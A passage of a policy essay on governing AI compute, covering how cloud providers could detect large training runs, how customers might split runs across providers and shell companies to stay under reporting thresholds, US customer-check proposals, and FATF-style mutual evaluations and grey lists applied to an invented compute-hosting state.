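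In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, software trained on records from more than 3,000 computing jobs could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But the jobs in this kind of research mostly came from the researchers themselves, so they were tidier than commercial work, and nobody was trying to hide anything.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate could mean that most reports concern innocent customers. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs a year, 10 of which are training runs that the government wants to hear about. If the software flags all 10 and 5% of the rest, the government receives about 60 reports, about 50 of them on innocent customers. The provider would have to investigate flagged jobs before reporting them, as a bank's analyst does.

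Even after investigating a customer, a compute provider still cannot tell what a large model is for. Every payment a bank handles has another party, and a transfer to a chemicals dealer suggests something about the sender, but a training run has no other party to investigate.

"Confidential computing" uses protected hardware to hide a customer's work even from the compute provider, which for now leaves the provider with less to check. With further development, it might help with checks by letting a customer prove particular facts about a job, such as the type of data it used, without revealing anything else.

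### How many chips a large run needs

The amount of computing is much easier to establish. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that multiplies a chip's peak speed by its utilisation (the share of that speed it achieves), the number of seconds in use and the number of chips. The formula also gives the number of chips needed for a run of a given size.

From October 2023 to January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required American developers to report training runs larger than 10^26 operations, as Rahman recounts in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). This example assumes that a developer wants to finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days (7.776 million seconds) and achieves 40% utilisation. An H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI training in 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations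 a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training.

- Work done by one chip: 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.08 × 10^21 operations
- Chips needed: 10^26 ÷ (3.08 × 10^21) ≈ 32,500

A newer chip cuts the number of chips needed by more than half. The B200, the model in ByteDance's Malaysian plans, performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the same number format. Each would do about 7.0 × 10^21 operations in the 90 days, so the run would need around 14,300. The 36,000 chips ByteDance wanted to use could finish it in 36 days. Both chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a provider that does not know which format the customer uses could make an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two.

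An order of this size is hard to overlook. On H100s, it comes to 70 million chip-hours. At two dollars per chip-hour, the customer would owe 140 million dollars.

If Ridgeway divides the job equally among four providers, each supplies about 8,125 H100s and counts 2.5 × 10^25 operations. That is a quarter of the threshold, so none of them reaches the first warning, at 50%.

A provider could be more cautious and assume that the chips always run at full speed. Its estimate would then be 6.25 × 10^25, enough for the first warning but not the second, and Ridgeway could avoid both by using six providers. The cautious method would also flag many other customers, because anyone who rented 13,000 H100s for 90 days would appear to have reached 10^26, whatever they used them for.

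American banks had to report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars in a day, so people with something to hide split their deposits into smaller amounts. This is called structuring, and Congress made it a crime in itself. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls the AI equivalent "compute structuring".

Splitting a training run between providers used to be impractical, because the chips had to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods let distant groups of chips work separately for longer. When INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet, the groups synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Splitting a run still wastes some computing power, but even if half were wasted, Ridgeway could divide a threshold-sized run evenly among four providers and each would count only half the threshold.

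Each provider's record is accurate, but only someone who adds up all four can see a run of 10^26. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers report each customer's total twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, or to accredited auditors. It also suggests a platform for providers to share information. The half-yearly reports would help investigators afterwards but would come too late to stop a run. Ridgeway could start on 1 January and finish three months before the reporting period ended. To stop a run, someone would have to combine the providers' running totals while it was still under way.

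Whoever runs the pool must also recognise that the four customers are really one. If Ridgeway rents from one provider and three new companies with different directors rent from the others, adding up usage by customer still gives four harmless-looking totals, each a quarter of the whole. Usage has to be totalled by beneficial owner, but *Global Shell Games* showed how easily a person could buy a company that hid its owner. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement that companies disclose their owners, which took effect in January 2024, would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

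Borders cause a similar problem. If two of the four providers are in Indonesia and report to nobody, an American pool of reports covers only half the run. Pooling therefore requires states to adopt compatible reporting duties and exchange the resulting information, as financial intelligence units do.

### What the United States has proposed

The Commerce Department tried to introduce customer checks in January 2024. Its proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covered American companies that rent out computers on which customers can run their own software ("infrastructure as a service"). The original concern was foreign hackers, who would rent American servers, carry out an attack and move to other servers before investigators could catch up. Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 required the department to propose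 identity checks for foreign customers, and Executive Order 14110 extended this effort to AI training in 2023.

Under the proposal, providers would collect every customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would have to verify identity only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Each provider could design its own procedure, as long as the procedure let it form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. The department left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. Providers would keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account, compared with at least five years for a bank.

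The proposal focused closely on resellers, which buy computing power from a large provider and sell it on. A reseller can stand between the provider and the real user, much as a company-formation agent can stand between a bank and the real owner of a company. American providers could work with foreign resellers only if those resellers ran equivalent checks, and would have 30 days to end the relationship after receiving evidence that a reseller did not.

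Providers would also have to tell the government when they knew that a foreign customer was going to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability and, as in clause 5 of the draft offence, wilful blindness. The department planned to set the technical conditions for such models separately and update them. It did not propose a general duty to report suspicious customers, and only asked for comments on whether providers should have to submit "red flags".

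Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal had no size threshold for identity checks, which would have applied even to free trial accounts. The department estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, depending on how many telecommunications resellers also sold computing. Its definition of a provider excluded foreign subsidiaries of American providers, so an American company's subsidiary in Malaysia that rented out its own machines would have had no duty to check its customers unless it also resold its parent's services.

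The rule does not appear to have taken effect. AGORA's database of AI laws lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the AI-training reports and the checks by foreign resellers. A presidential notice of March 2026 on the cyber emergency, published on govinfo, still lists Order 13984, so the department may still be able to impose the basic identity checks. Order 14110 only told the department to propose identity checks, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) overstates its effect when it describes the order as having imposed them and set a working precedent.

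A January 2026 draft bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would also have required providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Providers would have had to tell the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency if a customer was linked to certain foreign entities. The department would have had 180 days to write the regulations.

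The bill that Gottheimer introduced in June with John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, appears to be much milder. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's press release, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) would let providers report suspected misuse by customers associated with American adversaries, but would not require them to. Moolenaar says in the release that the bill will require companies to verify their users, but that does not match the release's own description or the bill's official title. The title mentions only exceptions for notifications to the government. The House sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee.

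The press release also explains that even a voluntary scheme needs a law because American companies currently generally may not disclose a customer's content or records to the government. This is almost the reverse of R.20 and R.21. A bank that suspects Ridgeway must report it and has legal protection for doing so, while a cloud company that reports Ridgeway may be breaking the law. If a country copied the customer checks without changing such rules, its providers would learn a good deal about their customers but could not report it to the government.

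*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, describes two Senate bills from July 2026. One would give the National Security Agency access to the most capable models at least 21 days before release. The other would make data centres with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more disclose their water and electricity use. The firm mentions no duty in either bill to check compute customers. For now, export rules put stronger pressure on providers to find out who owns a customer. Since November 2026, these rules have required a licence for some data centres serving Chinese-owned companies, as Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

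### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites some critics' objection that customer checks by cloud companies are incompatible with privacy law. The objection seems weak at 10^26 operations, because the customers are companies spending many millions of dollars and the personal information concerns a few owners and managers whose banks already hold it. The provider can also count operations from its billing records without reading customers' data.

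The objection becomes much stronger if governments want providers to monitor how people use finished models. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many generated by software, instead of a few long jobs for identifiable customers. Monitoring individual requests also directly affects users' privacy, because a request may contain a medical question or a private letter.

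Trade secrets are a more serious problem for large training runs. A rival would learn a lot from knowing how many chips a company had rented and when the job would finish. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all rent out computing power and also build AI models or invest in companies that do. If they pooled their records directly, each would learn about its competitors' plans, and American competition law might forbid that.

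Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Companies could also keep their reports from competitors by sending them to a government office whose staff are legally bound to secrecy, as banks do. But the office would hold a detailed picture of the whole industry's plans, which foreign intelligence services would want to see.

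Some of the biggest users of compute own it, so there is no customer for a provider to identify. Google, for example, trains models on its own chips in its own data centres. Egan and Heim suggest that the scheme might also cover large companies' internal use, and Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not be able to avoid the checks by classifying its computing as internal. Without such a provision, the checks would apply to start-ups that rent compute but miss some of the companies most able to build a dangerous model.

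Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent 274.1 billion dollars on financial-crime compliance in 2022, including 40.7 billion in the United States. But banks have to check ordinary people and small shops. If a thorough investigation of Ridgeway cost 100,000 dollars, it would add less than 0.1% to a bill of 140 million. Two hundred such investigations a year would cost the whole industry 20 million dollars. Cost is therefore a weak objection to checking only the largest customers, though a fair one to the 2024 proposal, which would have covered every customer.

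The number of customers may not stay small. Egan and Heim expected the computing used for leading models to keep doubling every six to twelve months, which would bring more developers over a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce the burden, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. Ansari suggests that a model needing 10^26 operations of training might instead need only 10^24 if it did more computing each time somebody used it. On the assumptions above, a training run of that size would take 325 H100s for 90 days and cost about 1.4 million dollars. Too many companies can place such an order for anyone to commission an intelligence report on each of them.

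A two-level scheme, which Egan and Heim also raise, seems the most sensible answer. Providers would run simple identity checks on many customers and keep the expensive investigation for the few who approach the threshold. The simple checks would also make it easier to notice that four modest customers had the same owner.

A government would still need to know whether providers were doing any of this. Egan and Heim proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department, but worried that it would understand the technology less well than the companies it supervised. The unit could start by posing as a customer, which requires little technical knowledge. Findley, Nielson and Sharman did this with only email accounts and invented consultants. Far fewer companies can rent out 8,000 advanced chips than can sell a shell company, so a regulator could approach all of them as a fictitious customer like Ridgeway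 and record which ones asked for a passport.

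## How states examine one another's laws and results

A regulator can learn how its own providers behave by sending them fictitious customers, but other governments have little reason to trust its account of the results. In finance, the FATF addresses this problem through mutual evaluations by experts from other countries. The country under examination must show that its measures work, and the assessors need not assume that they do.

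### From questionnaire to published report

The FATF (2022) set out the procedure two years before the current round of evaluations began and has amended it several times since. An evaluation team usually has five or six assessors, including at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. According to the FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), the team that visited Singapore in July 2025 came from Australia, China (an assessor from the central bank), India, Indonesia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

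Assessors must complete a training course, sign a confidentiality agreement and disclose conflicts of interest. Finding enough of them is hard, so the FATF (2024) decided to charge any member that has not contributed its share of experts by June 2031.

Seven months before the assessors visit, the country answers a questionnaire about its laws. Each Recommendation consists of several criteria, and the assessors mark each criterion as met, mostly met, partly met or not met. They reexamine only those Recommendations where the country's rules or the FATF's have changed since the last evaluation, and carry over the old ratings for the rest. A law counts only if it is in force by the end of the visit. Meanwhile, other governments report how well the country has answered their requests for help. The country later sends in evidence of results, mainly statistics and case studies.

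The visit takes about three weeks, including nine or ten days of meetings. The assessors can ask to meet banks and other businesses without a government official present. In Malaysia, they held over 70 meetings with public authorities and met 45 private organisations, according to the regional body, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG, 2025). Countries prepare thoroughly. A slide presentation by Labuan FSA, the regulator of Malaysia's offshore financial centre, shows a mock visit scheduled for 2024. Rehearsing may well improve a system, but it also means the assessors see the system at its best.

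On the last day the team hands over a written summary of its findings. It then has six weeks to write a first draft with provisional ratings, and the country has four weeks to comment. A second draft goes to the country and to outside reviewers, who in Singapore's case came from Finland, Israel and the World Bank. The reviewers can criticise the draft but cannot change it. The team and the country then meet to resolve what disagreements they can.

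All FATF members receive the report six weeks before the plenary. A working group picks out the main points of disagreement, usually five and never more than seven. The plenary discusses the report for three or four hours, and the country can defend itself. The plenary changes the text only by consensus, so a single friendly or hostile government cannot change a rating. After a last check for quality and consistency with other reports, the FATF publishes the report. In Malaysia's case, assessors visited in February 2025, the plenary adopted their report in October, and the FATF published it in December.

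Regional bodies evaluate states outside the FATF's membership. In principle, they should use the same procedures as the FATF, or similar ones, under its *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up Universal Procedures*.

### Ratings for laws and ratings for results

Assessors rate a state's technical compliance with each of the 40 Recommendations as compliant (no shortcomings), largely compliant (only minor shortcomings), partially compliant (moderate shortcomings) or non-compliant (major shortcomings).

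Effectiveness has a separate scale and a separate list of 11 "immediate outcomes", the results that a good system should produce. They cover:

- understanding of risk and national coordination (outcome 1)
- international cooperation (2)
- supervision and customer checks in finance (3) and in other gatekeeper businesses, such as law firms and casinos (4)
- information on who owns companies (5)
- the use of financial intelligence (6)
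- money-laundering prosecutions (7) and the recovery of criminal assets (8)
- terrorist-financing prosecutions (9) and sanctions (10)
- proliferation-financing sanctions (11)

The ratings are high, substantial, moderate and low. A country rated "moderate" needs major improvements, so the rating is worse than it sounds. A country rated "substantial" needs moderate improvements, and one rated "low" needs fundamental ones.

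The ratings determine how closely the FATF monitors a country afterwards. Under the 2022 text, a country went into "enhanced" follow-up if it had one low or non-compliant rating, five partially compliant ratings, or six moderate ones. A partially compliant rating on any of six core Recommendations, including R.5 on terrorist financing and R.10 on customer checks, had the same effect. Much worse results led to a referral that could end with the country being publicly listed.

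### A shorter cycle and a three-year deadline

The current round, the fifth, began in 2024, and its first reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, came out in December 2025. In February 2026 the FATF announced that it had adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore (FATF, 2026), and in June it adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye. A full cycle should now take six years, compared with an average of ten for earlier rounds (FATF, 2022).

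Each report also includes a roadmap of "key recommended actions", which the country should complete within three years. The assessors choose these mainly from the outcomes they rated moderate or low, normally no more than two or three for each. The FATF's president sends the list to the responsible minister. Singapore received 12 actions in February 2026, including improving checks on the accuracy of its company-ownership register and doing more to pursue complex, high-value laundering cases.

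After three years, the FATF rates each action as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. For a country in enhanced follow-up, experts from other countries do the analysis. A country in regular follow-up, such as Singapore, grades its own progress on effectiveness, and the other members receive its report for information. The deadline is therefore less strict for countries that have done fairly well, though the plenary can demand an outside analysis if a country admits to falling short.

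The trade news site AML Intelligence points out that the officials who report to the FATF are often the ones who should be carrying out the reforms, so reporting can take time away from that work. It also expects the more specific recommendations to help countries, since many did not know in the previous round how much progress would be enough.

### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia and Singapore both host large data centres and trade in the chips they use, so any scheme for checking compute customers would need both countries to take part. Their FATF evaluations show how well each runs a similar scheme in finance. Singapore's ratings come from its full report, and Malaysia's from the FATF's summary, *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025).

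| Subject | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist-financing offence (R.5) | Compliant | Largely compliant |
| Terrorist-financing prosecutions (outcome 9) | Substantial | Substantial |
| Terrorist-financing sanctions (outcome 10) | Substantial | Moderate |
| Proliferation-financing sanctions, law (R.7) | Compliant | Largely compliant |
| Proliferation-financing sanctions, results (outcome 11) | Substantial | Moderate |
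| Supervision of financial firms, law (R.26) | Largely compliant | Compliant |
| Supervision and checks in finance (outcome 3) | Substantial | Substantial |
| Supervision and checks in other businesses (outcome 4) | Moderate | Substantial |
| Information on company ownership (outcome 5) | Moderate | Moderate |

Malaysia's and Singapore's laws meet the FATF's standards almost equally well. Each country is fully compliant with 24 of the 40 Recommendations. Malaysia is largely compliant with the other 16, while Singapore is largely compliant with 14 and partially compliant with the two on the ownership of companies and trusts. Neither country received a high rating on any measure of effectiveness. Malaysia had five moderate ratings, and a sixth would have met the 2022 threshold for enhanced follow-up.

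Malaysia has convicted seven people of financing terrorism since 2019, whereas its 2015 evaluation found no prosecutions. The prison sentences ranged from 18 months to six years, and the assessors doubted that they would deter anyone. They also found that lawyers, company-formation agents and similar businesses checked whether a customer's own name was on a sanctions list but paid less attention to people acting for someone on the list. A compute provider that checked customers this way could miss a sanctioned laboratory that rented chips through a trading company.

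Malaysia's biggest weakness was turning money-laundering investigations into convictions. It had recovered about 8 billion euros in criminal assets, but about three-quarters of this came from one exceptional case, the theft of billions from the state investment fund 1MDB. Without that case the total was 2.03 billion euros, according to The Star's *Malaysia has recovered RM37.63bil in assets, a 15-fold increase* (2025).

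Singapore's rating on proliferation financing fell from substantial in 2016 to moderate, Singapore Law Watch notes, even though it had prosecuted 22 people and eight companies for breaching its North Korea sanctions regulations and other export controls. The assessors judged its efforts against its exposure to this crime, which they considered among the highest of any jurisdiction because of its location, port and banks. Businesses had filed 732 suspicious-transaction reports related to North Korea, but the authorities had frozen assets in only one case, worth 22.3 million Singapore dollars, and penalties were low. Offices that register ships for foreign states knew very little about their sanctions duties, and some are inside embassies, where they may have diplomatic immunity.

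A rating measures how closely a country's actions match what the assessors think its risks demand, so two countries can do the same things and receive different ratings. The table therefore doesn't show that Malaysia stops more North Korean money than Singapore does.

The finding on company ownership matters most for checking who buys compute. Singapore has a central register of beneficial owners, but the government does little to verify the entries and relies on company-formation agents to get them right. The register also leaves out foreign companies that have not registered in Singapore, even if they hold bank accounts there. A compute provider in Singapore that looked up a customer with an offshore holding company, such as the fictional Ridgeway, could find no entry or an unverified one.

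Governments read these reports selectively. Singapore's Ministry of Finance titled its announcement *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*. The FATF praised Singapore's coordination as probably among the best in the world, but also concluded that its system "must be sharper in producing demonstrable and consistent risk-based results".

### Whether any of this reduces crime

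The FATF has found that countries' results lagged far behind their laws. Its April 2022 *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. However, while 52% of the assessed countries had the necessary laws on company ownership, only 9% met the standard for effectiveness in that area.

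The rise from 36% to 76% is good evidence that evaluations, together with the threat of listing, get laws passed. The ownership figures suggest that passing a law is the easier part. FATF said in its *Handout 5th Round Procedures* (2022), from the same month, that it had used the previous round's results to redesign the next one.

The criminologist Michael Levi, the economist Peter Reuter and the sociologist Terence Halliday argue in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* (2018) that the available data cannot show whether anti-money-laundering (AML) rules reduce crime. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much money criminals launder, so nobody can tell whether the amount is falling. Evaluations rely instead on counts of official activity and on cases that the country under review has chosen to present.

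Singapore's figures show how hard it is to judge enforcement by counting investigations. The police opened 11,189 money-laundering investigations in five years and sent 7,594 of them to prosecutors, who charged 682 people. Courts convicted in 82% of the prosecutions, mostly of minor offenders who had let fraudsters use their bank accounts. More than 80% of the investigations began with a complaint from a victim of online fraud, so the number could double because the police were working harder or because fraudsters had cheated twice as many people.

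Some of the judgements rest on even weaker evidence. Nearly all of the financial supervisor's work in Singapore consists of routine checks that it does not select by risk, and Singapore keeps no complete statistics on what they cover or find. The assessors relied on case studies to conclude that the checks were reasonably effective. This is defensible, since they questioned the people involved and had access to the files. But the rating is an informed opinion, and a different team might have given a different rating.

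None of the 11 outcomes is a fall in crime, so the evaluation does not test the claim, made by the FATF's president when Malaysia's report came out, that countries implementing the standards make "people and communities safer".

In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), the New Zealand researcher Ronald Pol estimated that rules against money laundering affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. He also estimated that complying with them costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover from criminals.

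These estimates are rough. Egan and Heim cite a compliance cost of about 274 billion dollars a year. At Pol's ratio of a hundred to one, authorities worldwide would recover less than 3 billion dollars a year. Singapore alone confiscated assets worth 2.9 billion US dollars between 2020 and 2024, or nearly 600 million a year. It would be surprising if one small country accounted for a fifth of the world's total, even with an unusually large case in those years, so Pol's ratio may be too pessimistic. But even if it were five times too high, compliance would still cost 20 times as much as the authorities recover.

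In October 2025 the FATF approved new guidance to address "low levels of recovery of criminal assets around the world" (FATF 2025), having already strengthened its standards on the subject. More broadly, it says it has identified the shortfall in results and redesigned its evaluations to focus on it. That is a fair answer to the 2022 findings, but not to Levi, Reuter and Halliday, because more emphasis on results will not produce the missing data on how much crime there is.

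Defenders of the rules also object to judging them by confiscations. Bank records help convict people of fraud, corruption and drug trafficking, whether or not anyone recovers the money. The rules may also deter some criminals and make laundering more expensive for the rest. Banks would do some of the checking anyway, to protect themselves from fraud. These points are reasonable, and Pol's ratio leaves most of them out. But deterrence cannot settle the argument for either side, because the existing data don't record crimes that people decided not to commit.

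There is evidence that mutual evaluation gets countries to pass laws and finds specific failures that a government would probably not have publicised, but it is unknown whether this reduces crime.

### Five outcomes for compute

Assessors of compute controls would find it even harder to measure the harm those controls are meant to prevent. Terrorist attacks and frauds happen often enough to count, but the worst misuse of a large AI model might happen once or never, so a decade without a disaster would prove little. Assessors would do better to rate things they can test for themselves. The illustrative scheme below has five outcomes and uses the FATF's four ratings.

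1. The government knows where large numbers of advanced chips are and who controls them.
2. Compute providers know who their large customers are, and somebody adds up each customer's use across providers.
3. A supervisor finds providers that fail to check customers and makes them improve.
4. Prohibited customers quickly lose access, and people who knowingly supply them face prosecution.
5. The authorities help other states in time to stop a training run.

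Suppose the assessors visit Calder, an invented island state with cheap electricity and six large compute providers. Calder has copied word for word the draft compute-supply offence and a model duty to check customers, so it would earn top ratings for technical compliance.

For outcome 1, the assessors compare customs records with the providers' inventories. Calder has imported 60,000 B200 chips, and the providers report having 52,000. Of the other 8,000, a trader has re-exported 3,000 with a licence and the providers have scrapped 1,500. Nobody can account for the remaining 3,500. These are only 6% of the imports, but at 40% utilisation they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a year. They would draw around 6 megawatts before cooling, so the assessors next ask the electricity company about large new customers. They also choose two data centres on the morning of the visit and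 count the chips there. They rate the outcome moderate.

Calder's register of large customers lists 40 names. The assessors draw ten files at random and find that the provider has traced ownership to a natural person in seven. In two others the provider stopped at a holding company, and in the last it named a local clerk who is plainly not the real owner. A test customer, modelled on the shell-company experiment, approaches all six providers, and four ask for identification before discussing a contract. The assessors then add up chip use by owner, which nobody in Calder has done, and find that two apparently unrelated customers have the same owner. Each has used 6 × 10^25 operations, so their combined use has passed the threshold. The assessors rate Outcome 2 as moderate too.

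The supervisor has carried out 24 inspections of six providers in three years, which seems a respectable number, but it announced every one two weeks ahead. It found faults in 19, followed up on five, and imposed a single fine of 20,000 dollars, though one contract for a large training run can be worth 140 million. The assessors rate outcome 3 low because the supervisor finds faults but does almost nothing to get them corrected.

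Providers have sent the authorities 31 reports of suspicious activity, which led to four investigations and no prosecutions. In a market this small, that could mean that Calder has no offenders or that it doesn't catch them. The assessors therefore test the providers by adding a fictitious company, which already rents a few chips from each of them, to the list of prohibited customers. Five providers cut the company off within a day and the sixth takes 11 days. With no prosecutions to examine, the assessors base their moderate rating for outcome 4 on this test.

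Other states have asked Calder for help nine times. It answered six of the requests, after an average of 70 days, and three are still open. Calder is rated low on Outcome 5 because its help could come too late. A large training run might last 90 days, so the customer could be about to download the finished model by the time Calder replied. The same delay would be tolerable in a tax case, where the bank records will still exist next year.

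| Outcome | Main evidence | Calder's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Location and control of chips | Customs records, inventories, physical counts | Moderate |
| 2. Knowledge of large customers | Customer register, sampled files, test customers | Moderate |
| 3. Supervision | Inspection reports, repeat visits, fines | Low |
| 4. Cutting off and prosecuting | Exercises, suspicious reports, court cases | Moderate |
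| 5. Help to other states | Log of requests, feedback from the states that asked | Low |

The most useful evidence here comes from the assessors' own tests. They would have learned little from the number of inspections and reports of suspicious activity, for the reasons that Levi, Reuter and Halliday give. A compute evaluation could be better than a financial one in this respect, because assessors can test all six of Calder's providers but only a tiny share of banks and their customers.

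The slow pace of evaluations would be a worse problem. Singapore's report describes the country as it was in July 2025 and came out ten months later, and the next one may be six years away. A cluster the size of the one ByteDance planned in Malaysia could be built, used to train several models and become obsolete between two visits. The physical counts and test purchases would have to take place every year, perhaps with a full evaluation every third year.

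### What the assessors would need to see

The FATF treats everything in an evaluation as confidential until publication and lets countries redact documents. Host governments must guard the assessors' meetings against listening devices. These protections seem to work tolerably well in finance, where a Chinese central banker can help examine Singapore. Confidentiality would be harder to maintain for evidence about compute purchases, because some assessors would come from states whose companies compete with the customers in the files.

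The customer register is the most commercially sensitive item, since AI developers could infer their rivals' training plans from it. Inventories of individual data centres reveal a provider's spare capacity and bargaining position, and could help someone planning a theft or sabotage. Files on beneficial owners contain personal data. Inspection reports may describe security holes the provider has not yet fixed.

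Reports of suspicious activity and open investigations have to stay secret. If an intelligence agency put a customer on the prohibited list, the reasons may be classified. A foreign state that requests help also has a say in who sees the request, and it might not want third countries to know whom it is investigating. Completed prosecutions are usually public, and a government could safely publish the results of test purchases as totals.

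Assessors can do most of this work without customers' names. A provider could replace each name with a number, using the same number for every company with the same owner, and assessors could still add up use and pick files at random. Somebody would have to check that the numbers matched real owners. The host country's audit office could do that with one or two assessors whom both the host and the customer's home state accept. The published report would give only national totals and ratings.

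Military computing is harder to check. No major power would let foreign officials count the chips in its defence ministry, and few states would join an evaluation that required it. But if a government can declare chips to be military without proof, Calder can explain its missing 3,500 by saying the army has them. The assessors could ask for purchase records or check that a military site uses enough electricity to run that many chips. If Calder refused both, they could at least publish the number of chips it had declared but not let anyone verify.

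## Grey lists, black lists and the pressure they exert

A government with ratings like Calder's could publish the assessors' report and change nothing, but it would risk being put on one of the FATF's public lists, which banks worldwide consult. Much of the FATF's reputation for getting laws passed rests on these lists, though the evidence that they work is more mixed than that reputation suggests.

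### From a bad report to the grey list

The FATF's International Co-operation Review Group examines jurisdictions that might belong on a list. Most come under review after a poor mutual evaluation. The group can also review a jurisdiction that stays out of its regional body or blocks publication of its evaluation. An FATF member or a regional body can also nominate a jurisdiction that poses a particular threat.

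The FATF sets numerical thresholds for poor performance. In the previous round, it referred a country to the group if it was rated partially compliant or non-compliant on 20 of the 40 Recommendations, or on three of the six core ones. It also referred countries for weak results, meaning low ratings on six of the 11 outcomes, or low or moderate ratings on nine with at least two of them low. The current round uses similar tests.

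More countries fail these tests than the group can follow, so it has to choose which to review first. It used to give priority to any country with a financial sector worth more than 5 billion dollars, which brought in many poor ones. In June 2024 FATF (2024) announced that members had approved new criteria, and that October FATF (2024) explained them. A country that fails the tests now gets priority if it is an FATF member, if the World Bank classes it as high-income (unless it has only one or two banks), or if its financial sector exceeds 10 billion dollars, measured by broad money (roughly cash plus bank deposits). The least developed countries don't get priority unless members agree that one poses a significant risk. The FATF expects the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list.

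A country under review normally has a one-year observation period to work on the actions its evaluation recommended. A least developed country can get two years. If the group sees too little progress, it draws up an action plan with deadlines, and the government has to commit to the plan at a high political level. The plenary then announces the listing. A grey-listed country has therefore agreed, at least formally, to do what the FATF wants.

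To get off the list, the country has to complete the plan, and then experts visit to check that the reforms are in place in practice. Monaco joined the grey list in June 2024. In June 2026 the FATF gave its reforms a preliminary pass but still wanted to inspect them on site, as Tanti reported in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (2026). Monaco was still on the list in mid-October, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). The plenary removed it on 30 October, 28 months after listing it.

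The 2024 criteria almost certainly did not affect the current list. They apply only to the new round of evaluations, whose first reports came out in December 2025. Because of the one-year observation period, no country from that round could join the list before the February 2027 plenary.

### The lists after 30 October 2026

The grey list had 22 jurisdictions in June, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). The October plenary removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, which leaves 18.

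| List | Jurisdictions | What the FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Consider the FATF's findings when assessing risk |
| Black list, extra checks | Myanmar | Apply enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk |
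| Black list, countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Restrict financial ties |

Vietnam is in the most danger of moving from the grey list to the black list, as Myanmar did in October 2022. In October the FATF expressed "significant concern" at Vietnam's pace and said it would consider next steps if it saw no tangible improvement by the next plenary, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by the Finnish financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta. But investors have shown little sign of punishing Vietnam. Foreign companies invested a record of about 25 billion dollars there in 2024, its first full year on the grey list.

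The FATF asks every country to end its banks' correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, close any branches or subsidiaries those banks have in its territory, and limit business with North Korean persons. The measures it asks for against Iran include barring Iranian banks from opening branches abroad and foreign banks from opening branches in Iran.

Iran's case has lasted much longer than Monaco's. The FATF suspended countermeasures in 2016, when Iran accepted an action plan, and restored them in February 2020 because Iran had not carried out the plan. Iran has since joined the United Nations conventions against organised crime and terrorist financing, but with reservations that the FATF considers far too broad. In September 2026 Iran reported one small advance, a framework for receiving foreign requests to freeze assets. Finanssivalvonta notes that the FATF still finds Iran's terrorist-financing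 offence inadequate and wants its primary legislation rewritten to remove all exceptions. If Iran ratifies and implements both conventions in line with the FATF standard, the FATF will consider suspending the countermeasures again.

The most severe listing, applied to Iran and North Korea, has produced the least reform. American sanctions had already cut most Iranian banks off from the dollar, and North Korea had hardly any lawful finance to lose. The FATF even says North Korea's connections to the international financial system have increased. If the lists work, they work on countries that do ordinary business with foreign banks and want to keep doing it.

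### How a listing reaches a bank customer

When the FATF grey-lists a country, it asks governments to take its findings into account, and the consequences depend on national law. It does not ask banks to treat every customer from that country more strictly.

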